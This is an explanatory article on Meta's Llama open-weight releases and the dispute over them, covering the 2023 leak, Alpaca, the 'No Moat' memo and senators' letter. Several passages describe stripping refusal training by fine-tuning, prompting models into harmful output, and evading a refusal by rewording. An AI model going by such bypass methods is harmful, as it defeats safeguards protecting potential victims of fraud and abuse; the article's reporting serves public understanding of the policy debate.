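# Meta's Llama releases in the dispute between accelerationists and AI safety advocates

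## What Llama is and who argued over it

Llama is Meta's family of large language models, programs that write text by predicting one word after another. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, announced the first Llama in February 2023. CJR's *Meta wants an open AI world. Is that a good idea?* (2024) recounts that Meta gave its model away while competitors charged for theirs. At first only researchers who applied could get the model, but from July 2023 it was available to almost anyone.

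Anyone with a copy of Llama can run and alter it without asking Meta. That made Llama, and the Muse models that followed it in 2026, the usual example in a long argument over whether powerful AI models should be free to download. Accelerationists, who want people to build and spread AI faster with little restriction, welcomed the releases. Many safety advocates, who campaign or do research to reduce severe harm from AI, worried that Meta could never take back the technology it was giving out. Many of the people who argued hardest belonged to neither group.

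### What a download contains

When people download Llama, they get mostly a very large file of numbers. A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic in which each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, adds up the results and passes the sum on. Stanford HAI's *What are Weights?* describes these stored numbers, called weights, as setting the strength of the connections between artificial neurons. During training, a program compares the network's guess at the next word in a passage of text with the real word, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. After enough repetitions, the weights hold what the model has learned.

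Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts. Running the trained model costs far less. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 14 gigabytes, so a good home computer can run it.

With a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, the weights stay on machines the developer controls. Users send requests and get answers back. The developer can monitor that traffic, refuse requests, close accounts, fix a fault for everyone at once, or withdraw the model. Some developers also sell fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples to change a model's behaviour, but customers do it through the developer's service.

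A person who has downloaded the weights has none of these constraints. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patient data to anyone. A programmer can fine-tune it for legal drafting or for a language that large companies neglect. Users can also remove the model's safeguards. Developers fine-tune models to decline harmful requests (refusal training), but more fine-tuning can undo this, and a user can delete any code that filters requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that attackers can study an open-weight model for as long as they like to find weaknesses that similar closed models share.

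Developers also cannot fully undo a release. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take the files down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a real barrier to casual users, but this does not affect copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot force anyone to install it, and products built on the old version keep its flaws.

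Hardly anyone in the dispute denies these facts, but people disagree about how much weight to give them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a document about controlling the risks, begins with four kinds of benefit: outside scrutiny of models, research by universities and safety organisations, wider adoption, and a spread of power beyond a few countries and laboratories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that such benefits may outweigh the added risk when a model is not capable enough to be dangerous. Arguments over a particular Llama release are therefore usually about how capable the model was and what people could already do without it.

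### Open weights and open source

From Llama 2 onwards, Meta called its models "open source". The term comes from software, where the Open Source Initiative (OSI) maintains a written definition of it. In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, OSI welcomed the wider access to the models but rejected the label. Its definition forbids a licence to discriminate against persons or groups (point 5) or fields of endeavour (point 6). Llama 2's licence did both, restricting commercial use for some very large companies and listing prohibited purposes. OSI's argument against such lists is that nobody can know in advance which uses will turn out well. Linux, the free operating system, reached medical devices and rockets because its licence did not restrict how it could be used.

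A later post, the Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, called the newer licences worse and said they shut out everyone in the European Union. That claim is too broad, because the Llama 4 licence's clause on Europe, as quoted by a reader on the Initiative's forum, concerns multimodal models, which handle images as well as text.

Apart from the licence, the objection is that Meta publishes the weights and the code for running them but withholds the training code and training data. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the training or trace a bias to its origin, and the Open Source Initiative (OSI) argues that they can make only superficial changes. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024) dates OSI's Open Source AI Definition to the end of October 2024. The definition requires that people have the freedom to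 use, study, modify and share a system, and that they have what they need to do so in practice. Llama is an open-weight model because anyone who accepts the terms may download it, whether or not the licence meets OSI's standard.

OSI objects that Meta was not open enough, which puts it at odds with both Meta and most safety advocates. It wants Meta to drop the list of forbidden uses. A safety advocate would keep the list but doubt that it achieves much, since a licence deters only people whom Meta can find and sue.

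### The releases

The table below lists the main releases, with sizes in billions of weights, also called parameters. From Llama 4 on, some models use only a share of their weights to produce each word, and the table labels that share "active".

| Date | Model | Size (billions) | Terms of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | 7, 13, 33, 65 | Researchers on application; no commercial use |
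| July 2023 | Llama 2 | 7, 13, 70 | Download; commercial use allowed, but companies with over 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission |
| April 2024 | Llama 3 | 8, 70 | Download; same user limit |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | 8, 70, 405 | Download; same user limit |
| September 2024 | Llama 3.2 | 1, 3, 11, 90 | Download; no licence to the two larger, image-reading models for people and firms based in the EU |
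| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | 109 and 400 (17 active in each) | Download; no licence for people and firms based in the EU |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | not published | Closed; private preview for selected partners |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | 30 | Download |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | 816 (42 active) | Download; companies earning over $20 million a month need a separate licence to put it in products |

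Fortune (2026) judged the first Muse Spark more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, though Meta said at the launch that it hoped to open later versions. Four months later, Fortune (2026) reported, Meta launched Glimmer for use on laptops and promised to open a larger model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes that larger model running on two desktop Apple computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, which is just enough to hold it at about one byte per weight. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, finds that the model's licence still has most of the restrictions that he and others had criticised for years, including an acceptable use policy, and expects many users to ignore them.

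### The accelerationists

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), began as a joke at the expense of effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good and had come to see AI as a leading danger. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates the launch to May 2022, when a Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced it in a post he later admitted was a bit of a "shitpost". The founders had met in Twitter's live audio rooms. In one session, recorded in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Jezos recalled that they had bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety. In December 2023 Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google before founding Extropic, a start-up that designs AI chips.

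Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, start from the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis that matter with energy flowing through it tends to rearrange itself to capture and use up more of that energy. They treat life as one result of this tendency, intelligence as a faster version of it, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that steers resources towards whatever helps civilisation grow. They also borrow the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. In their view, variety lets a civilisation adapt, and regulation suppresses variety. They add that a central authority works from oversimplified models and incomplete information, and that nothing corrects it if the people at the top become corrupt. They conclude that society should leave a new technology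 to the market, and that intelligence need not stay in biological bodies.

Much of this reasoning is unsound. England's hypothesis is contested, and even if it is right, a physical tendency is not a reason to act. A reader commenting on the original post compared the argument to a doctor declining to treat cancer because death returns nutrients to the soil. Fisher's theorem concerns heritable differences in a breeding population, and the notes apply it to markets and laws only by analogy. The case against a single controller still stands, but it owes more to free-market economics than to thermodynamics. It is also the part relevant to Llama, because it applies to a dominant company as much as to a government.

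The link to model weights came through the movement that grew up around the notes, since the notes contain nothing about weights. Roose's *The Automation Race* describes the movement's coming-out party in San Francisco in November 2023. The party was titled "Keep AI Open", and a sign there showed a neural network over the words "Come and Take It", a slogan of American gun owners. Roose reports that adherents preferred open-source AI to control by big corporations. Verdon made the same argument a year later in an interview with Reason, *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), saying that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at any task, should stay beyond the control of any one corporation or government.

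By then the movement had wealthy supporters. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023 that named Beff Jezos one of its patron saints, according to 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, also supported the movement. It still had no foundation or list of members, and supporters disagree about its cosmic claims. In *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, Dodds quotes one engineer who takes the "thermodynamic will of the universe" literally and an investor, Nick Davidov, for whom e/acc just means that more progress will pay for repairing the harm progress does. The founders also deny that they oppose work on making AI reliable. Accelerationist opinion of a given Llama release therefore has to be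 judged from what particular people said about it.

### The safety advocates

The safety camp is older and better organised. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-founded by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, turned to the dangers of advanced AI in 2005, but few people outside a small circle paid attention until ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called in an open letter for laboratories to pause work on anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and for governments to impose a moratorium if they did not. In May the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the "risk of extinction from AI", which leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed.

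These appeals reflect two fears. One is loss of control, in which capable systems pursue ends that their makers did not intend and cannot stop. The other is that someone will use AI to kill on a large scale, for instance with a biological weapon. Open weights matter to both because a pause, recall or ban works only if someone can switch the system off, and no one can do that once the public has downloaded the weights. Andrew Critch, who runs an AI safety research firm, told Dodds that many in e/acc either did not believe in the threat of extinction or "think that it's okay".

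The heads of closed laboratories signed the May statement, which gave accelerationists their easiest reply. Limits on free models would suit companies that sell access to their own, and The New Atlantis records the suspicion that the laboratories were courting regulators to gain an advantage. The suspicion may be fair to some signatories, but it isn't evidence about whether the danger is real. It also fits some signatories badly, such as Emad Mostaque, who signed the March letter and had founded Stability AI, a company known for releasing image generators openly.

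Safety researchers as a group do not want every model closed either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) credits open weights with decentralising power and making safety research possible. It distinguishes between models that might allow acute misuse if anyone could download them, models that might concentrate power or hold back science if their owners kept them closed, and models that might be dangerous either way.

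### People outside both camps

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, shared the accelerationists' conclusion but also had business reasons for it. His 2026 essay argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, which is close to Verdon's position. Analysts cited by CJR pointed out that Meta, unlike Google, Microsoft and Amazon, sells no cloud computing, so a free model that every cloud provider hosts costs Meta little in lost sales and hurts its competitors. Still, Meta kept the first Muse Spark closed in April 2026 and postponed opening the series until later versions. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told Dodds that competitive pressure explains the major events in AI better than anyone's ideology does, and Meta's record partly supports that view.

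Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, was the best-known scientific defender of Llama. He argued that talk of extinction was premature because language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, and that governments should regulate products rather than research. In October 2023 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, gathered signatures for a statement that supported openness but conceded that open models carry risks. Many academics signed or agreed because no university could afford to train such a model and researchers can examine little of a closed one. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMa 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog* reported that EleutherAI, a research group that releases its own models, applauded Llama 2's licence but in the same message accused Meta of spreading misinformation by calling it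 open source.

Meta's critics were just as mixed. The US senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Zuckerberg in June 2023 about fraud, malware, harassment and breaches of privacy. These are ordinary consumer-protection concerns and don't depend on any view about whether AI will cause human extinction. Tristan Harris, a former Google employee, was known for campaigning against the harms of social media before he took up AI. Scholars of AI ethics such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender had studied bias and exploitation in AI systems for years and had little patience with either camp. Molly White, in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, argued that effective altruism and accelerationism both draw attention away from people AI already harms, which benefits those who profit from it. The philosopher Émile Torres, a former member of the circle around Yudkowsky,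 called the quarrel between the two movements a "family dispute".

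## The leak of the first Llama model in March 2023

Meta intended the first Llama, then spelled LLaMA, for researchers rather than the general public. In its announcement of 24 February, *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta argued that few groups could afford to train or run large language models, which made it hard for outsiders to find out why the models produced bias, toxic comments and false information. Meta had trained fairly small models on a large amount of text, up to 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so that people with modest equipment could study them.

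### How the files got out

Researchers from universities, industry laboratories, governments and civil society could apply for access through an online form, and Meta decided case by case. A New York Times report, reprinted by the NZ Herald in May, described the process as little more than giving Meta an email address and waiting to be vetted. Successful applicants got a download link and agreed to a licence that ruled out commercial use. Once they had complete copies of the weights on their own machines, Meta relied on them to follow the licence.

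The arrangement lasted a week. On 3 March somebody posted a torrent of the model on the message board 4chan, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. People downloading a torrent pass pieces of the file to one another, so a company has no single server to shut down. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* dates the post to the evening of Thursday, 2 March, and attributes it to a user called "llamanon", in a thread for people who role-play with chatbots. Someone then filed a request on Meta's GitHub code page for the company to distribute LLaMA by torrent to save bandwidth. The request included a link to Meta's application form, apparently to mock the form.

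Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn, made the leaked model much easier to download. His torrent download was going to take more than 16 hours, so he looked through the files that had already arrived and found a working download link, the one Meta had sent to whoever leaked the model. He posted about it on Twitter. Meta shut the link off within two hours, at about 2 a.m. Presser spent 90 minutes copying all four sizes of the model, about 235 gigabytes in total, to a storage service that doesn't charge for downloads. He assumed that thousands of people got the model this way.

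The link is also the best clue to the leaker's identity. Presser inferred that the files came from an approved applicant rather than a Meta employee, and he thought Meta could identify the person by checking its records for the link. That is plausible, but the link would identify only the applicant Meta sent it to, who might have shared it or had it stolen. Meta would not discuss the origin of the leak with The Verge. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer, compared the leaked files with the version Meta distributed and found that they matched.

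Meta's public response was mild. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quoted a spokesperson who acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the release strategy as a balance of responsibility and openness. *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023) reported that the company would not give up open research. Meta also asked websites to take copies down. On 20 March an agent for Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice against Presser's download script, and GitHub removed the original repository and its copies, 403 in total. The script only downloaded the weights from elsewhere, and the notice did not affect the torrent.

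### What people built with it

The leaked model was hard to use at first. Meta had not fine-tuned it for conversation, so it continued whatever text a user typed instead of answering questions. It also had no refusal training for users to remove. Early testers were disappointed, including one who asked about the meaning of life and got a rambling reply that included "I'm not really a party girl". Presser blamed the settings in Meta's sample code, which made word choice too random and did nothing to discourage repetition. After changing them, he thought the largest version came close to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, based on a few hours of asking it Star Trek questions.

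Hardware was the other obstacle. Stella Biderman, director of EleutherAI, told The Verge that most people did not own machines able to run the largest version. Programmers reduced the memory that the smaller versions needed through quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks the smallest LLaMA from about 14 gigabytes to about 3.5, with some loss of quality. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a free program that runs such compressed models on an ordinary processor, without the specialised chips language models usually need.

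Willison (2023) logged the next few days in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*. The table below combines that log with a timeline from an internal Google memo, which Patel and Ahmad (2023) published that May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. The costs are for fine-tuning and exclude what Meta spent on training LLaMA.

| Date in 2023 | Development | Speed or cost |
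|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Smallest LLaMA runs on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer with 4 gigabytes of memory | 10 seconds per token |
| 13 March | Smallest LLaMA runs on a Pixel 6 phone | 26 seconds per token; a day later, 1 second on an older phone |
| 13 March | Stanford announces Alpaca, which follows instructions | Under $600 |
| 18 March | LLaMA runs on a MacBook's ordinary processor | Fast enough for practical use |
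| 25 March | The company Nomic releases GPT4All | $100 |
| 30 March | A group from several universities releases Vicuna, a chatbot | $300 |
| 3 April | Berkeley releases Koala, a chatbot | $100 |

Alpaca had the most influence of these because its makers published their method. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, started with 175 instructions and answers written by people. They prompted text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's paid models, with samples of these to generate more in the same style, until they had 52,000 examples, at a cost of less than $500. They then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on the examples for three hours on eight rented chips, for less than $100. When the five student authors compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had produced them, they preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

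The Stanford group publicly acknowledged that a cheap training recipe would help people with bad intentions, but judged that the benefit to research was greater. They added a content filter to the public demonstration and a statistical watermark to its output, though they admitted that anyone who trained their own copy could avoid both. They also asked Meta for guidance before releasing Alpaca's weights.

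The Stanford researchers took the demonstration down on 21 March. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) quoted the official reasons, which were hosting costs and inadequate filters. The New York Times reported that Moussa Doumbouya, a Stanford researcher, had got the system to explain how to dispose of a corpse undetected and to write in support of Hitler's views. In a private chat, he compared distributing it to the public to leaving grenades in a grocery store. Tatsunori Hashimoto, who led the project, said the team had grown worried about misuse outside research. But taking down the website stopped few people other than casual visitors, because the code and the examples stayed online and a programmer named Eric Wang had already published a method for doing similar training within hours on a single gaming graphics card.

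Stanford's work is weak evidence about the leak. Meta's programme was intended for applicants such as university laboratories, and the team followed the licence and consulted Meta, so Alpaca could have existed without 4chan. The leak's connection to the first notorious misuse was also disputed. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, described a chatbot nicknamed BasedGPT that users had prompted into hate speech. The chatbot's maker, Alfredo Ortega, said he had downloaded the model legitimately. The leak gave access to hobbyists whom Meta would probably have turned away, or who would never have applied.

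### The "No Moat" memo

Schneier and Waldo (2023), in *Big Tech Isn’t Prepared for A.I.’s Next Chapter*, took the burst of activity as a sign of how AI would develop, since outsiders had made training much faster and shrunk models enough to fit on a laptop. A Google employee made the fullest version of that argument in an internal memo, writing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, meaning an advantage that keeps competitors out. Fortune (2023) named the author as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer, who had circulated the memo within the company in early April. Google told MIT Technology Review (2023) that an employee had written it but that it was not official strategy.

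LLaMA was his main evidence. He wrote that the public got its first really capable model at the beginning of March, and that a month later people had versions that followed instructions, handled images and ran on phones. He credited much of this to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap method of fine-tuning. Suppose one of a model's grids of weights, W, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning may change all of them. LoRA leaves W unchanged and learns a correction made by multiplying two thin grids, B (4,096 by 8) and A (8 by 4,096), so that the model uses W + BA. Together, B and A contain 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as W. People could train such a correction overnight and share it as a small file separate from Meta's weights.

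Sernau concluded that customers would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good, and that giant models were slowing Google down because nobody could improve them quickly. He called Meta the "one clear winner" because thousands of people were now improving its design for free. He advised Google to publish some small models of its own.

Sernau was right that adapting a model had become cheap, but his evidence that the adapted models had nearly caught up was much weaker. He wrote that the best of the small models were "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT". The claim that Vicuna matched Google's chatbot, Bard, relied on GPT-4 as the judge, a method Sernau himself called suspect. For Koala he cited a test in which people preferred it to ChatGPT, or had no preference, more than half the time. That figure counts every tie in Koala's favour, and people still chose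 ChatGPT slightly more often than Koala. Alpaca's 90 to 89 result came from a test by its own developers. A small model can do well in such comparisons by imitating the style of a good answer, and they give little idea of how it would cope with hard problems.

He also left out most of the cost. He contrasted what outsiders did for $100 with what Google struggled to do for $10 million, but the $100 paid only for the last step of training. Meta had paid to train the base model, and the New York Times put the usual cost of such training in the tens of millions of dollars. Alpaca's examples came from an OpenAI model, and Vicuna's came from conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online. These projects were cheap because Meta and OpenAI had already paid to develop the models they relied on. Schneier and Waldo also blurred the distinction between training a base model and modifying one.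 People were modifying Meta's model on their laptops, and quantisation shrinks a model's file without reducing the number of weights.

Patel and Ahmad said when they published the memo that they disagreed with it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told The Verge that he thought it was real but rejected its conclusions, though he had not read it closely. The memo's forecast did not hold up well. Meta kept releasing small models, but it also built giant ones, which Sernau had thought a handicap. Its largest open model had 405 billion weights by July 2024 and 816 billion by October 2026, and in between it kept the first Muse Spark closed. Its competitors were still selling access to closed models in 2026, three years after Sernau had written that OpenAI "doesn't matter". He was more accurate about Meta's short-term gain. Fortune (2024) reported that the leaked model became popular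 with developers because it was free and very good for its time, and that senior researchers at Meta then pushed for a fully open Llama 2.

### The predicted spam

Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher who later ran experiments on removing Llama's refusals, responded to the leak on Twitter: "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts." He called open-sourcing such models "a terrible idea". Phishing messages trick people into giving away passwords or money, and they work better when they mention the victim's job or friends. A language model could save the time it takes to write these messages one by one. People using LLaMA for this would not face the account checks and monitoring that OpenAI could apply to its customers.

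Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubted this. Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute ten days after Meta's announcement, they pointed out that models only slightly weaker than LLaMA had been public for years, and said they knew of no documented case of malicious use outside a research study. They did know of many cases of careless or lazy use, such as students cheating and a news site publishing financial advice full of errors, so they thought malicious cases would have come to light too. They also questioned the economics, arguing that a spammer's difficulty is finding the few people who will fall for a scam, and that some spammers write clumsily on purpose so that only the most gullible reply. This is a good argument about bulk spam, but it works less well for targeted phishing, where the attacker has already picked the victim and wants to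 be convincing. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves thought that personalised conversation was probably the biggest threat from language models.

Yann LeCun's defence in the New York Times report was that nobody can prevent people from creating harmful text but social networks can stop it from spreading. This may hold for propaganda on Facebook, but social networks can't stop phishing emails, which go straight to their targets.

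Narayanan and Kapoor proposed that people should rethink the risk if there were still no reports of malicious use a few months after the leak. The proposal was fair, and more than most people in the argument offered, but a lack of reports would be only weak evidence that LLaMA did no harm. A program running on a criminal's own computer sends no records to Meta, and the text it produces carries no label. Investigators who find a well-written phishing email usually can't tell whether it came from LLaMA, ChatGPT or a person. A general rise in phishing would not prove Ladish right either, because ChatGPT had come out three months before the leak and criminals could use that too. Testing his prediction would require measuring marginal risk, meaning the harm LLaMA added to what people could already do, and he gave neither a number nor a date.

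The Verge and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* printed warnings about misuse but described no actual spam campaign. The worst examples in the New York Times report, two months later, came from a researcher testing Stanford's demonstration. On that evidence, both Ladish's forecast of a wave of spam and the confident replies to it were unproven. Presser, who had spread the files, expected the benefits to outweigh the harms by at least ten to one, but he also described how someone could connect a model to a telephone and have it constantly try to swindle grandparents.

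### Whether access controls can work

People on both sides thought the leak had discredited Meta's compromise. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all", with a model still largely closed to the public but available to any malicious person who looked for it. *Runaway LLaMA* argued for openness on similar grounds, saying that bad actors would use the leaked copy while conscientious researchers obeyed the licence and went without. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew the opposite lesson, writing that each widely distributed model was another gamble because nobody knew everything these models could do. He saw policy discussions turning towards how to control proliferation.

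Presser and Sernau went further and treated control as futile. Presser, posting as shawwn, wrote in the notes to his script that determined hackers could get the model anyway. Sernau called Google's and OpenAI's control over their models "a fiction", because anyone with bad intentions could use a free one instead.

The leak does not support so broad a conclusion. Meta sent complete copies to many people and relied on every one of them to keep a promise. If each of n recipients independently has a probability p of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 per cent, that is 63 per cent for 100 recipients and over 99 per cent for 500. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why careful vetting would not have been enough once the list grew long. Meta's safeguards were also weak. Presser found that the download link worked for anyone who had it. The copies may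 have been traceable, but tracing can only deter people who expect to be punished, and it can't undo a leak.

OpenAI and Google, by contrast, kept their newest models closed at the time. Vice described the LLaMA leak as the first time a major technology company's proprietary model had leaked, so keeping models closed had apparently worked until then, though a thief could still steal one or a disloyal employee leak it. A company can also let outside researchers run experiments on its own machines, which gives them more access than a chat window without handing over a copy. This would have suited some of the research Meta wanted to encourage, but it costs the company more and lets it decide what critics may examine.

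Sernau's other point is harder to answer. If a free model is good enough for a criminal's purpose, restricting a better one does not stop that criminal. But this depends on the purpose. Nobody could recall the leaked LLaMA, which could probably write a passable phishing email. That is little help in deciding whether to restrict a later model that can do something no free model can. Presser accepted the distinction. He compared the alarm to the fuss over GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that had caused no widespread harm, but he thought models might become dangerous within ten years. When people asked him whether he would want strangers experimenting with nuclear weapons in their basements, he answered, "No, but we're not there yet."

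Biderman had a more ordinary worry, that companies would stop trusting academics with their models. In June, two senators on the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) complained to Meta about the leak. Zuckerberg still defended open release that month, arguing that current systems were limited, but he accepted that superintelligence would require a rethink, The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI* reported. Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's AI research, told MIT Technology Review that openness was right for now, but that she did not know whether it would still be Meta's strategy in five years.

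## The senators' letter to Meta in June 2023 and the answers to it

On 6 June 2023, three months after the leak, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had let it happen. Blumenthal chaired the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. In May they had heard Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agree with calls for a new agency to regulate AI. Their letter gave Meta nine days to answer nine questions. Also on 6 June, Marc Andreessen published an essay arguing that governments should put no restrictions on open models.

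### What the senators granted and what they objected to

The senators acknowledged the benefits of openness before criticising Meta. They wrote that open software and data help science, and that many experts "compellingly argue" that outsiders with access to a model can find and fix its weaknesses. Researchers with a full copy can do work that is hard to do on a closed system such as GPT-4. The senators also worried that if expertise stayed in a few companies, innovation would suffer and the largest firms would become even harder to displace.

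The senators objected that developers could update and control closed models more easily once people abused them, "at least at this stage" of the technology. They were right, but they needed examples to show how often closed developers catch abuse and how much harm uncontrolled copies cause.

### The evidence in the letter

Much of the senators' evidence concerned other companies' models. Their example of a harmful open model was Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, which people had used to make violent and sexual pictures, including fake pornography of real people. The harm is serious, but it is weak evidence about LLaMA, which produces only text. The senators also misreported their one statistic. They wrote that pornographic deepfakes feature women 96 per cent of the time, but according to the headline in their own footnote, 96 per cent of deepfake videos were pornographic.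 That count dates from 2019, three years before Stable Diffusion came out.

The senators also listed cases in which people had used ChatGPT to produce malware, phishing, financial fraud and obscene content involving children. They reasoned that if people could abuse even a closed model, an open one would be worse. That is a fair inference, but the same cases weaken the complaint about LLaMA, because if criminals could already get phishing emails from ChatGPT, LLaMA added less risk.

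The senators cited two reported cases involving LLaMA itself. In the first, people had used it to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. This deceives the other person, but it is much less serious than the crimes the senators had in mind. The second was Alpaca, which they said Stanford had taken down over incorrect information and troubling answers, but Alpaca did not depend on the leak. On spam and cybercrime, the senators wrote only that it was "easy to imagine" criminals adopting LLaMA.

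The senators' most vivid evidence was a test in which ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone pretending to be the recipient's son and asking for money to get out of trouble, while LLaMA wrote it. The senators did not say who ran the test, which size of LLaMA it used or how many attempts it included. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to refuse some requests, while LLaMA was a base model without such training. A fairer test would have compared LLaMA with one of OpenAI's own base models.

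The difference still mattered to anyone choosing between the two models, and Meta had chosen to release one with no refusals. But refusals would not have helped much, because anyone with the weights could remove them. One such note is also not much of a threat, since a swindler can write it in two minutes and could probably get it from ChatGPT by leaving out the word "pretending". A language model would be more useful to a swindler for writing thousands of different notes and answering the replies, which the senators did not test.

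### The charge that Meta had not assessed the risk

The senators' harshest charge was that Meta "appears to have failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment" before the release. They inferred this from what Meta had published. They wrote that LLaMA's research paper and model card, a short document describing a model and its limits, contained technical measurements of bias but little about preventing abuse. OpenAI had published much more about GPT-4. This difference is some evidence for the charge, but Meta could have assessed the risk privately, and the senators asked whether it had in the first question of their letter.

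GZERO Media's *Why Meta opened up* later reported that Meta's lawyers had warned that an open release could cause more trouble with regulators, who might worry about criminals and foreign adversaries using the model. Zuckerberg sided with Yann LeCun, who wanted to go ahead. This supports the senators' claim that Meta must have anticipated abuse. It doesn't answer the charge, because a warning about regulators isn't an assessment of how likely the files were to leak and what people could do with them.

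The senators went too far in describing the leak. They put the word "leak" in quotation marks and followed Meta's account of it by noting that LeCun had called open models key to the company's commercial success. A reader could easily conclude that Meta had wanted the files to get out, but the senators gave no evidence for that, and Meta had sent GitHub a takedown notice in March.

The senators' questions were better than their examples. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and what it had done to stop them passing on the weights. They also asked whether Meta had tracked the use of LLaMA in fraud and spam aimed at its own users, which few others could do. Their fifth question was why Meta had not let researchers use the model through an API (a connection to software on the company's own machines) or in a restricted "sandbox".

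The sixth question was whether Meta had a policy on when not to make a model public, based for instance on its size or its ability at particular tasks. It is the most useful of the nine, because someone who thinks LLaMA is harmless could still want such a limit for later models. The last two were about whether Meta trained its AI on what people post on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. These came from an older dispute over privacy, but open release makes the risk greater because Meta could not remove personal details from copies that others had already downloaded.

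### Meta's response

Neither Meta nor the senators appear to have published a reply. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but he told employees that week that Meta was still committed to an "open science-based approach" to AI research. He came closest to answering the sixth question in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Analytics India Magazine quoted him as saying that, at the current stage, "the equities balance strongly in my view towards doing this more openly". The Decoder reported that he thought open release was the best way to get feedback on safety until AI reached superintelligence. He gave no test for superintelligence, and a model could be dangerous in the wrong hands long before reaching that point.

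Meta's next actions answered the senators more clearly. A week after the letter, VentureBeat relayed a report that the company was preparing a version of LLaMA for commercial use. On 18 July, six weeks after the letter, Meta released Llama 2 to the public for free, as Confino (2023) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source*.

Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg again in November 2023, in a separate dispute over children on Facebook and Instagram. They joined four other senators in demanding documents on what Meta's executives knew about harm to users' mental and physical health, according to Senator Blackburn's office in *Bipartisan Senators Demand Documents from Mark Zuckerberg After Newly Unsealed Court Filing* (2023).

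Blumenthal returned to open models at a hearing on 25 July, a week after Llama 2 came out. *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, published by his office, records the answers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said the growth of open models was heading down "a very dangerous path", because a developer who releases one loses all control over it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, pointed out that somebody could cheaply adapt a model that cost $100 million to train and use it for trolling. He wanted careful evaluation before each release. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said open-source developers should start thinking about whether they ought to be liable for releasing something "ripe for misuse".

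### The reaction of open-source supporters

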